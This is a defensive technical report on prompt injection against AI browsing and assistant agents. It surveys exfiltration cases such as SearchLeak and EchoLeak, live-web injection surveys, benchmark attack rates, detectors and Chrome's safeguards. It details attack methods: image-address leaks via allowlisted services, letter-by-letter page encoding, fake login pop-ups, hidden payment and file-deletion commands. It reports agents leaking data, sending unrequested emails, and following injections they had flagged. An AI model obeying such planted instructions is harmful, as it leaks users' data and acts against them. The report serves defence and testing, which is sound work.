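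An allowlist of domains controls only the first server that receives a request, and data can still reach an attacker from there. Some services fetch other addresses on request, as Teams did, and some websites redirect visitors to any address specified in a link. A domain may also host pages for many customers, one of whom may be the attacker. Restricting the list to the operator's own domains, as Reddy and Gujral recommend, would not have helped here because Teams belongs to Microsoft.

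A year later, the data security company Varonis found the same weakness in the same product. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link to Copilot's search page with instructions hidden in the address, much like the link in CometJacking. When an employee clicked it, Copilot searched their mailbox and wrote an image into its answer, with an email's subject line in the image's address. A subject line can be enough for an attacker because it sometimes contains a login code. Microsoft's safeguard turned images into harmless text only once the answer was complete, and by then the browser had already sent the request for the image. The request went to Bing, which was on the allowed list, and Bing's search-by-image feature fetched the supposed image from the attacker's server.

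Microsoft fixed SearchLeak and rated it critical. It gave the flaw a numerical score of only 6.5, while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). In July 2025, between the two disclosures, Microsoft wrote that it blocks known leak methods deterministically, using rules that hold whatever the model writes, and looks for variants after each report. Microsoft evidently missed at least one allowed service that fetches outside addresses. Varonis advises security teams to treat every such service on an allowlist as a possible way for data to leak, and to make an answer safe before the browser displays any of it.

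### Controls on what leaves

Willison (2025) lists EchoLeak among similar leaks in a dozen products. He calls their three shared conditions the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. To be useful, a company assistant needs access to private data and often has to read text that could be hostile. Outbound channels, which Trail of Bits' model covers under CTX_OUT, are often easier to give up.

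The simplest measure is to stop loading remote images in answers. This removes the attacker's zero-click route, though employees lose some illustrations. If the assistant must show images, the operator can fetch them through its own server and block any address it has not approved beforehand. Reddy and Gujral expect either measure to stop a leak like EchoLeak, but do not expect tags around outside text to do so on their own. They inferred this from the published attack and did not test it.

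Links need different treatment because people want to follow them. An assistant can show the full address behind the link text and ask before opening it. The employee may then notice a readable name or account number at the end of the address, but not if the attacker has the model encode the data to look like the meaningless strings in many ordinary addresses. Frequent warnings also train people to click through them, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) acknowledges.

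OpenAI therefore tries to ask only about web addresses that might contain private data. A crawler with no access to anyone's conversations records the addresses it finds on the public web. ChatGPT can automatically load an address if the crawler has already recorded exactly that address, since such an address is unlikely to contain this user's data. Otherwise the system tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. A shop's page for a kettle would pass this check, but it would fail if an employee's home address were added to the end of the page's web address. EchoLeak's image would also have failed, even though it came from a Microsoft domain, because the model had just composed its web address.

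The check is inconvenient on sites that ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, because OpenAI asks for confirmation of every link there. It can also miss data that an attacker spreads over several requests. Suppose an attacker publishes 26 pages, one for each letter, and waits for the crawler to record them. An agent following injected instructions could then spell out a password by opening the pages in the order of its letters, and each address would pass the check. Microsoft describes a simpler version, in which an agent reveals one bit by using a tool or not. The design of Claude's tool for fetching web pages had impressed Willison as a defence against such leaks, but he reported in 2026 that another researcher, Ayush Paul, had found a hole in it.

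OpenAI calls its mechanism Safe Url and says it also applies the mechanism when Atlas opens a page and when ChatGPT's Deep Research feature searches or browses. Safe Url covers data in web addresses, so it does not cover the leaks in Wang and colleagues' tests, in which Atlas wrote data into a page.

A stricter option is to cut off live web access. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced such a setting for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off file downloads, Deep Research and the agent that operates a browser. It suits a lawyer who needs answers from confidential files and can accept old web pages, but not a buyer who wants an agent to place orders.

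OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page lists several gaps that a deployer has to close or accept. The mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also does not automatically turn off connected apps in company-managed workspaces, so an administrator must decide which apps staff can use in the mode. OpenAI advises against any action that writes data where an attacker might see the result, even in a trusted app. An injection in an uploaded file or a stored page can still make an answer wrong.

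Firewalls and proxies at the edge of a company's network can block requests to unknown servers, but they would have done little against EchoLeak because the employee's browser contacted Teams, which a company that uses Teams has to allow. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research in which a hidden instruction in an email made the agent search the user's Gmail and send what it found to an attacker's address. The request left from the provider's servers and did not pass through the company's network, so the company's own monitoring could miss it. The researchers who found ShadowLeak reported that it worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

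Edge rules are more useful when the agent runs on the deployer's own machines. The deployer can then send all of the agent's requests through a proxy that checks the final address after any redirects and blocks services that fetch other addresses. With a hosted assistant, only the provider can apply such rules, but the deployer can ask which domains the provider allows and whether any of them forward requests.

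## What hostile content has been found on the live web

Security researchers carried out the attacks on Comet, Atlas and Copilot to test those products. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts for text that other people had written for AI systems to read. They found 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, which is fewer than ten pages per million addresses. Most of the injections were meant to spoil the output of automated readers or keep them away, and only 13 were meant to steal data.

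### What the injections wanted and where they were

The researchers mainly used the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They added targeted searches through Censys and Shodan, which index servers connected to the internet. They looked for wording typical of known injections and checked the matches by hand. This method produces few false alarms but misses injections with unfamiliar wording, so they call their count a lower bound.

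They sorted the injections by aim:

| Aim | Injections | Hosts | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Orders to output random or endless text |
| Protect data | 4,093 | 1,795 | A ban on training models on the page |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | A word that any AI must include in its reply |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 | An order to drop earlier instructions, then a new task |
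| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | 139 | A demand for positive reviews only |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | A request for the system's hidden instructions |

An injection can have more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total. At least 1,617 of the 2,042 affected hosts had both disruptive and protective injections. This suggests that much of the disruption comes from site owners who want to keep scrapers away from their content.

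About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments in the code, metadata and data meant for search engines. HTTP headers, which a server sends along with a page, held 7,887 of them, about half of the total. A browsing agent that works from screenshots or displayed text would not normally see a header, so these injections mainly concern crawlers and other software that reads the whole response. Another 4,608 injections were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers opened those pages in January 2026, 2,703 of these injections were hidden by methods such as matching the text colour to the background, only 236 were visible to a visitor, and most of the rest were gone.

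Many injections had been online for a long time. Of the affected pages for which the researchers could find a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already had an injection then. This does not show how long a typical injection lasts, because the researchers started from pages that still had one in October 2025.

### Whether they worked

Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different injections and had 13 models summarise the pages containing them, giving each page to each model in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The researchers did not test the injections on complete agents.

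The format mattered more than the size of the model. The models obeyed in 3.9% of runs with plain text (8% for the small models), but in only 1.1% of runs with either the page's HTML code or a structured snapshot of the displayed page. Plain text removes the markup that would have shown the model that a passage was hidden. With the full server response, the models obeyed in 0.2% of runs, but about a quarter of all runs with that format produced no usable answer, usually because the input was too long for the model.

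In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway, for instance by switching to German. A warning in an agent's answer therefore does not show that the agent resisted.

The 1.6% figure is a poor guide to the risk from a determined attacker. Most of these injections were fixed texts aimed at any AI that read them, whereas Brave and Trail of Bits adjusted theirs until they worked on a particular browser. The test also ended with the summary, so it does not show whether an agent would then have clicked, paid or sent anything.

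### Google's 32% rise

Google searched several editions of the same archive, each with two to three billion pages, for phrases common in prompt injections. Most matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection, so Google also used its Gemini model to judge whether the suspicious text fitted the rest of the page, and had people review the results.

Many of the remaining injections were pranks, such as instructions to change the conversation's tone. Others were meant to add context to summaries, promote a business or deter AI readers, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google classed a small number as malicious because they were designed to steal data or delete files, and found that this category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

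Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't say whether the figure accounts for differences in size between editions. A few site owners copying the same text can also inflate the total considerably. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, one template accounted for 3,504 injections. Google describes most of the malicious examples as experiments or pranks that were unlikely to succeed.

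Google did not measure how many agents opened these pages, how many obeyed or what they lost, so its figures cannot give a rate of harm. Harm could even rise while detections fell, if attackers replaced many crude injections with a few effective ones. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as slowly filling with traps for agents, citing Google and the security company Forcepoint. Google's figures support the claim that more people are trying to hijack agents, but not that more agents are being hijacked.

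### Unit 42's cases and the gaps in all three surveys

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes 13 cases from the company's monitoring. The most elaborate was a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contained 24 attempts to make an AI advertisement checker approve the page. The scammers used invisible text, several languages, encoded text and a script that assembled the instructions after the page had loaded. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an advertisement checker in real use.

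Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker wanted, so a single hidden line telling an agent to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent would obey it. The company also sells products that block such pages. Of the aims it recorded, 28.6% were to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get past content moderation, but its report doesn't give the total number of aims.

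Unit 42 found that 37.8% of injections were visible on the page. Khodayari and colleagues found that only 5.1% were visible, even among injections in ordinary page elements. The two teams used different data and definitions, so neither figure describes the web as a whole.

Both surveys based on Common Crawl miss pages behind a login and most social media. They would also miss instructions that a script decodes only after the page loads. Khodayari and colleagues add that their search could overlook text in other languages, instructions inside images and pages that a site shows only to AI agents. Unit 42 caught some encoded and script-built text, but it can report only what its monitoring happened to detect. None of the three surveys covers private email, the route that EchoLeak used.

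### What hostile content can do

Besides injections, some kinds of hostile content have appeared on live websites, while the evidence for the rest comes from laboratories. A hostile page on a live website shows that somebody tried an attack, but not that the attack worked on an agent.

The simplest kind of hostile content is an instruction to the agent. Unit 42 found hidden text on two live websites instructing agents to open a PayPal link, send $5,000 and confirm the payment.

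A page can also state falsehoods that bias the agent's answer. Unit 42 observed an imitation of a betting site whose footer described it as the official site for India and the only source to trust. Perfectly separating data from instructions would not protect the user here, because an agent can repeat the claim without treating it as an instruction. The agent would have to check the claim against another source.

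A third kind of page imitates a login or dialogue box. The evidence is a laboratory demonstration from August 2026. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied 80 real web pages and added a pop-up to each. The pop-up presented logging in as necessary to continue, and had a fake login button and a close button. The login button led to a form for entering sensitive information. The attacker did not need to know the user's task or which model the agent used.

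GPT-4o wrote a message to suit each page's content. Two test models, one of them reminded to avoid suspicious instructions, then predicted what an agent would do. If both chose the login button, the researchers used the message. Otherwise GPT-4o revised it.

Guo and colleagues gave agents 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding or comparing information, along with invented personal data. They ran the Browser-Use agent program with four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the agents clicked the false login button in 93% of tasks and entered sensitive data in 86%. With GPT-4o in three different agent programs, the share of tasks with a leak ranged from 68% to 89%. Gemini and Claude were the most likely to fill in the form once they had clicked. The researchers suggest that being good at completing tasks made the attack more effective.

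These rates apply to agents that have already reached a hostile page, and the study did not measure how often agents reach one. The agents also had the personal data in their context windows from the start, so the results do not show whether an agent would give away a password stored only in a password manager. Guo and colleagues report that warnings in the agent's instructions and supervision of its actions reduced the leaks without eliminating them, but they give no figures. A search for typical injection phrases would probably miss such a pop-up, because many legitimate websites also ask visitors to log in.

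Some pages supply code for the agent to run. Unit 42 observed a live page with a "fork bomb", a command that copies itself until the computer runs out of resources, and a command to delete every file on the machine. A coding agent with access to a command line can run these commands, but an agent that can only operate a browser cannot.

Zscaler, another security company, found a subtler attempt to trick agents that help programmers. SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments* describes fake documentation for a Python library, filled with keywords so that agents searching for the library would find it. The documentation concealed a scam involving payments of only $1 to $5. Zscaler's director of security research told SC Media he suspects the attackers wanted to stay within agents' spending limits.

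Websites can also offer tools to agents, each with a written description that the model reads when deciding which tool to call. As a hypothetical example, a shop could describe a tool as checking a delivery date when it actually places an order. Guo and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which malicious tool descriptions changed agents' decisions, but none of the three surveys reports a case on a live website.

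Finally, text can persist in an agent's memory after the agent has left the page. For example, an agent might read in a review that the company has a new approved supplier of kettles and save this as a fact. Weeks later, it might order from that supplier, the attacker's shop, without opening the review again. Guo and colleagues cite laboratory attacks in which false records in an agent's memory influenced its later actions. The University of Washington researchers' tests of Comet showed that ordinary browsing can also leave traces in an agent's memory.

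### Who can write to a page

A page's address identifies the website, but several parties may have written what the agent reads there.

- The owner controls the whole page, including its headers and metadata. Khodayari and colleagues found 78.4% of injections in sites' own content. Unit 42 describes a spa's website with hidden text that asked AI systems for a glowing review.
- Users can write in the spaces the site gives them. Content that contributors had posted on platforms, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings, held 20.1% of the injections, and interactions such as comments held 1.4%. These shares would probably be higher if the archive included more social media.
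- Advertisers supply text and images that appear beside the site's own. Guo and colleagues cite a laboratory attack on web agents delivered through advertising.
- Embedded third parties provide components such as chat boxes and CAPTCHAs. A component that runs as a script in the page can rewrite any part of it. One in a frame from another origin can normally change only its own area, though some agents read that area together with the rest of the page.
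- Someone who has broken into the site may be able to change everything the owner can. An archived copy does not show who made a change, so the 78.4% may include some hacked websites.

A site's popularity is only a rough guide to its safety. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of injection among the 10,000 most popular sites than among less popular ones, but relatively high rates on job boards and shopping sites, even near the top of the ranking. Such sites often publish text from thousands of outside contributors, so a deployer that allowlists a large marketplace exposes its agents to text from any seller there.

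## How well agents resist injection in tests

Two defences against injection depend on a model's judgement. Developers can train the agent's model to ignore instructions in fetched content, or have a separate detector screen the content first. Both stop many attacks but can fail when an attack uses new wording.

To judge from an attack success rate how often agents fail, readers need to know what attacker was used, how many attempts it had and what counted as success. The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the document of test results that Anthropic publishes with each model) reports a coding test in which 0.56% of attempts succeeded. But the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and it succeeded at least once in 13 of them.

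### Training and detectors

Developers train a model to resist injection by giving it tasks in which the fetched content contains an injection, and adjusting it towards answers that continue the user's task. Because the model learns from examples, only a test can show whether it also resists injections that are worded differently.

A detector is often a small model trained on examples of hostile and harmless text. It scores each page before the agent reads it, and if the score is above a threshold, the program withholds the page. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless pages.

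Many of Anthropic's products use detectors called probes, which inspect the result of each action before the model uses it. Some products also offer an "auto mode", in which a classifier checks the agent's next action and blocks it if it is dangerous. An attacker then has to get hostile text past the probe and a harmful action past the classifier.

### Anthropic's figures for browsing agents

When Anthropic previewed its Chrome extension in August 2025, attacks succeeded in 23.6% of 123 test cases without safeguards and in 11.2% with them. That November, it tested the extension with Claude Opus 4.5 against a "Best-of-N" attacker, which tries and combines many injection techniques known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. According to Anthropic, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The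 improved safeguards also cut the rate for an older model, Sonnet 4.5, from 13.8% to 1.9%.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports figures for Opus 4.8 from May 2026. When the model reasoned at length before acting, 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. With that reasoning turned off and safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 environments. The rise from 8.0% to 31.5% probably reflects a harder test, since Sonnet 4.6 has a rate of 50.7% in the same table and its predecessor had 13.8% in November, so the figures from different dates don't form a trend.

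The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no injection succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. It describes the model as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software, which suggests that the safeguards were on. In these tests, Anthropic's attackers adapt their injections to each scenario and get many attempts at it.

In the coding test, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. With extended reasoning on, 7.03% of Shade's attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. Probes lowered these rates to 2.09% and 0.18%. Such results call for caution, partly because Shade had practised on earlier models before Anthropic used it on the new ones. Opus 5 may do less well once attackers have practised on it.

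Anthropic builds its probes into its own products, so a deployer that runs Claude in a separate browser program may not have the same protection. For that deployer, the figures without safeguards may be the better guide.

### OpenAI's attacker and its published results

In December 2025 OpenAI described a language model it had trained to attack Atlas, using reinforcement learning to reward injections that worked. The attacker proposes an injection, a simulator runs the agent on it, and the attacker receives a record of the agent's reasoning and actions before it tries again. In one attack it found, an email planted in the user's inbox caused the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

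OpenAI used such attacks to train a new model for Atlas, but it published no success rates from before or after the training, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped. OpenAI admitted the same month that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

The April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covers injection more narrowly than Anthropic's does. According to VentureBeat, its only section on injection is about known attacks on connectors, which link the model to services such as email.

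Gray Swan built a benchmark with British and American government institutes and several developers that allows a closer comparison. Its 1,130 attacks come from a competition, and each worked on several models. In Anthropic's results, an attacker with one attempt succeeds 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2% of the time against its own Opus 5. With 15 attempts, the rates are 20.0% and 2.0%. The gap is large, but Anthropic published the comparison itself, and the set of attacks is fixed.

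### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

A fixed test set of injections contains wordings that worked on some model when researchers collected them. If developers train a defence on those wordings or similar ones, it may block them but not new ones. A real attacker whose injection fails can rewrite it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers). The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The automated attackers repeatedly proposed an injection, ran it, scored the result and used the score to write the next one. More than 500 people also took part in an attack competition.

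MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, let through 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, but an adaptive attack succeeded against it 96% of the time. Two other defences change only the prompt. One marks out the trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the fetched content. The fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

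Three of the four detectors let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. One injection that got past a detector was written as a note about a company policy that required every calendar change to be logged by deleting a certain file. Like the email in EchoLeak, it reads as ordinary office business, so a detector without information about the user's task has little basis for flagging it. In a subset of scenarios attacked by both people and the automated search, the search succeeded in 69% and the people collectively succeeded in all of them.

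These rates are higher than most deployers should expect. The researchers gave the search the detectors' confidence scores, which an outsider would rarely see, and chose not to tightly limit its computing power. Their results still show that the original scores of 1% or 2% were poor evidence of robustness.

*MUZZLE*, from February 2026, applies the same idea to browsing agents. It first runs the agent on an ordinary task and records what it reads and clicks. It then ranks the places on those pages where an ordinary user could write, puts an injection in the most promising one and runs the task again. MUZZLE rewrites the injection if the agent ignores it, or moves it if the agent never saw it.

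On three imitation websites, MUZZLE's injections achieved the attacker's whole goal in 86.7% of runs, compared with 20% for fixed templates from an earlier benchmark. One successful injection sent the agent to a fake login page, presented as a check it had to pass to finish the task. The agent entered the user's password there in four of five runs. None of the agents had dedicated defences, and their models, such as GPT-4o, were already old, so the gap between the two methods is more informative than the 86.7%.

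The attack success rate in the study also depends on what counts as success. In one test, the attacker wanted the agent to install a webhook, a setting that would report activity in a code repository to the attacker. The agent took up this goal in four of five runs but never completed it, apparently because the form was too long. Counting only completed attacks would give a success rate of 0%, although the injection had hijacked the agent in most runs.

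### Detectors across page views and languages

Detectors that score well on their developers' own tests did badly on MUZZLE's injections. DataSentinel caught 32% of the hostile pages and wrongly flagged 5.5% of the clean ones. A detector from Protect AI caught 89.5% of the hostile pages but also flagged 98.2% of the clean ones.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project of Perplexity and two American universities, is the largest test so far. It contains 38,675 pairs of pages, each made up of a hostile page and a clean copy, so a detector can't score well by recognising the topic or the layout. In 32,187 of the pairs, the injection comes from a live website that Perplexity's agent had read. Each page comes in four views: its HTML code, Markdown text, an accessibility tree (the outline that browsers provide for screen readers) and a screenshot.

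The researchers tested general-purpose models as detectors against BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector of their own. The table gives results for five of the detectors. The share of attacks caught is calculated from the accuracy and false alarms the researchers report, and is approximate for Opus 5.5 because it refused to judge some pages.

| Detector | Attacks caught, HTML | False alarms, HTML | False alarms, Markdown | False alarms, accessibility tree |
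|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% | 7.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 15.1% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 22.7% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% | 68.7% | 71.1% |

The share of attacks a detector catches means little without its false alarm rate. Haiku 4.5 caught as many attacks as BrowseSafe-Guard, but it also flagged two thirds of the clean pages. BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on pages from the same collection as the test, so it may do worse on the pages a deployer's staff visit.

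Even the detector's 1.4% false-positive rate is high when hostile pages are rare. Khodayari and colleagues' survey found injections in fewer than ten pages per million. Across a million pages, the detector would flag about 14,000 clean ones, too many for anyone to review. The program can instead drop a flagged page and let the agent continue, but the agent may then complete fewer tasks. With BrowseSafe-Guard in front of it, an agent that read Markdown completed 91.2% of ordinary tasks, down from 97.9%.

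The same model can catch an injection in one view of a page and miss it in another. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single view and 87.7% when a flag in any of the three text views counted. That rule would presumably also add false alarms. Screenshots were much harder for some models. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 score fell from 78 on its best text view to 38 on screenshots; F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Deployers should test a detector on the view their agent uses.

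The paper provides less evidence on languages than its title suggests. The pages are in dozens of languages, and in 24.4% of pairs the injection shares no language with the page, usually because an English injection is on a page in another language. But Chen and colleagues give no detection scores by language. English appears in 34,457 of the injections, Japanese in 85 and Hindi in 18, so a detector could miss every Hindi injection with almost no effect on its overall score. A deployer whose staff read Hindi or Japanese sites has to test detection in those languages itself.

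A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it. The researchers gave 15 models the same pages twice, once to classify and once as part of a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection when classifying the page. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2.0%. A model counted as following an injection even if it only adopted the requested tone. In a stricter test, where the attacker's whole goal had to succeed, the original injections worked on Sonnet 5 in 2.05% of tasks.

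### From one attempt to many

If each injection attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. When p is 0.1%, it is still almost 10%. To keep it below 1%, a deployer would need p to be about 0.01%.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding against half of an agent's tasks and no chance against the rest. The average is again 1%, but the chance of a success within 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task is only 43%, because more attempts don't help against the safe tasks. In tests, too, success rates rise more slowly than they would if attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports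 that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with 100. Independent attempts would have given 99%. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. Independent attempts would have made success practically certain.

An attacker who learns from failures is more likely to succeed on later attempts. For 1,024 tasks, Chen and colleagues started with injections found on real pages and had a program revise them up to 64 times, using an analysis of why each attempt had failed. The middle column below shows what the formula predicts from the first attempt alone.

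| Agent's model | First attempt | 64 independent attempts | Measured, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.4% |

GPT-5.5 resisted first attempts better than Sonnet 5, but against a persistent attacker it failed on twice as many tasks. Failure rates also depended on the attacker's goal. When the attacker wanted to change something in an account or file rather than just alter the answer, they were 7.9% for Sonnet 5 and 28.5% for GPT-5.5.

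BrowseSafe-Guard helped less as this attacker made more attempts. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the agent's model, the detector lowered the attacker's success rate from 78.9% to 60.4% after eight attempts, and from 93.6% to 84.2% after 64. Users would have had little chance of noticing, because the agent also finished its assigned task in 182 of the 194 attacks that succeeded despite the detector and changed something.

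Attempts across an organisation are also linked. If 100 employees use the same agent to open the same hostile page, the outcomes will tend to be alike. The chance that anyone is affected is then lower than 63%, but an injection that works may affect dozens of people at once.

### How far to rely on better models

The case for relying on better models is stronger than it was in 2025. In Anthropic's coding test, one new model cut the attack success rate per attempt by more than 90%, although the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic calling Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet".

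A model that resists injection also helps where rules about websites do not. It may ignore a hostile review on a shop's own page, or refuse to add a false recommendation to a summary, and the deployer doesn't have to give up any useful access. Anthropic argues that its tests are harder than real life because a real attacker doesn't know how the agent is deployed and risks detection with every attempt.

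That argument holds for an attacker who has to practise on the victim. But anyone can install a commercial browsing agent, test injections on their own account and post one that works. MUZZLE assumes this kind of attacker. The attacker still won't know the deployer's internal tools or instructions. This offers some protection, but less against an injection that needs only the browser and a common webmail service.

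Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of everything the agent might face, up to 2.3% of all scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. The sample is not random, and attackers look for the weak cases. Nasr and colleagues point out that a test can show a defence is broken but can never prove it is robust.

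Whether a low attack success rate is acceptable depends on how much damage one successful attack could do. For an agent that compares kettles on public websites, a rate of 0.2% may be acceptable, and a better model may be all the protection the deployer needs. But one successful attack on an agent that can pay invoices or read the whole customer database could cost more than the agent will ever save, so the deployer also needs limits that ordinary code enforces regardless of the model's output.

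### Testing an agent with IPI-proxy

Published rates come from other people's tasks and settings, so deployers should also test their own agents. Many companies restrict their agents to an allowlist of sites, which prevents them from opening the hostile pages that a typical benchmark hosts elsewhere. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) describes a free toolkit that solves this problem by altering approved pages on their way to the agent.

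1. The tester sends the agent's web traffic through the proxy and lists the addresses whose pages it may alter.
2. The tester gives the agent a normal task, such as summarising a page of the company's documentation.
3. The proxy fetches the real page and inserts an injection from a library of 820, which the developers collected from six published benchmarks. The website itself doesn't change.
4. The agent reads the altered page and continues with its task.
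5. If the agent follows an instruction to send data to the tester's tracking server, the server records the request.

The tester can hide each of 820 injections in an HTML comment, in invisible text or in an ordinary-looking paragraph, and insert it at any of six places in the page, which makes 14,760 combinations. By comparing results, the tester can find out, for instance, that the agent ignores injections in comments but follows those in paragraphs.

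The paper describes the tool but reports no test results. The tool's main weakness is its fixed library of published attacks, which developers may already have trained their models on. Passing is therefore weak evidence that an agent is secure, though failing does reveal a real problem. A better test would have someone with full knowledge of the deployer's defences rewrite the injections that failed to suit the deployer's own tasks, as Nasr and colleagues recommend.

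The tracking server also records only data that reaches it, so it will miss a false summary, a changed setting or an email sent from the user's account. Testers can catch these by running each task on the clean page as well and comparing the answers and the state of the accounts. The clean runs also show how often the agent's detector blocks harmless pages. The proxy alters only HTML, so PDFs and images need separate tests. Testers cannot use it on an agent whose browser runs on a vendor's servers unless the vendor lets the deployer redirect the traffic.

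Some attacks will succeed, so the tester should use dummy accounts with invented data. If no attack succeeds in 30 runs, the true success rate could still be almost 10%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 runs without a success, and even then the result applies only to the mix of attacks tested. Changing the model or safeguards can raise or lower the success rate, so the deployer needs to repeat the test after each change.

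## Chrome's design for limiting its agent

Google's design for Chrome assumes that injections will sometimes influence the model. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls a model that reads web pages "inherently vulnerable" to them and describes the layers of defence Google has built around it. Parker was writing in December 2025, the month before Google launched the agent, called auto browse.

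### A kettle order, step by step

Suppose an employee asks Gemini in Chrome to find the best-rated kettle in a consumer magazine's online test and order it from an office supplier. The steps below combine Parker's design with Google's current help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. The planner is the model that reads pages and proposes actions.

1. Gemini drafts a plan. The employee checks it and clicks "Start Task".
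2. The planner proposes opening the magazine's site. A gating function, which sees no web content, decides whether the site is relevant to the task. If it is, Chrome adds the site to the read-only origins, which the planner may read but not act on.
3. If the planner wrote the web address itself, Chrome checks that it is a known public address, much as OpenAI's Safe Url does.
4. The planner reads the test. Chrome withholds any frame whose origin is not in the set, such as an advertisement. Meanwhile, a classifier checks the page for injections and blocks actions based on content it considers hostile.
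5. The planner proposes the supplier's site. The gating function adds it to the read-writable origins, where the agent may also click and type.
6. The planner proposes putting the kettle in the basket. A separate Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, receives details of this action but no page content, and decides whether the action serves the employee's goal. If the critic vetoes it, the planner tries another plan. After repeated vetoes, the planner can return control to the employee.
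7. The supplier's checkout redirects to a payment provider. The critic vets this new site too, although the page started the move.
8. Chrome asks the employee to take over and finish the payment.

The first version of the agent tracked only the read-writable set, which fits the University of Washington's finding in early 2026 that Chrome's agent could read a frame from another origin. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), a Google post from August, again describes limiting the agent to relevant sites but doesn't mention a separate read-only set. A deployer therefore shouldn't assume that Chrome now hides advertising frames from the model.

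Google now also lets Gemini Spark, an assistant that draws on connected apps and earlier chats, use auto browse in the employee's own Chrome, where it can access every site the employee is signed in to. If the computer is off, Spark may continue in a remote browser, where it has to stop when a site asks it to sign in. Berschadski says administrators at companies that pay for Chrome Enterprise Premium can apply the same data-loss rules to agents as to employees, for example to block transfers of financial data to public AI services.

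### What code enforces and what a model judges

| Layer | What it decides | What the decision rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Origin sets | Whether the agent may read or act on a site | Browser code, once the sets exist |
| Gating function | Which sites belong in the sets | A model's judgement, at least when the planner opens a new site |
| Address check | Whether an address the model wrote is already public | Code |
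| Critic | Whether an action serves the user's goal | A model's judgement |
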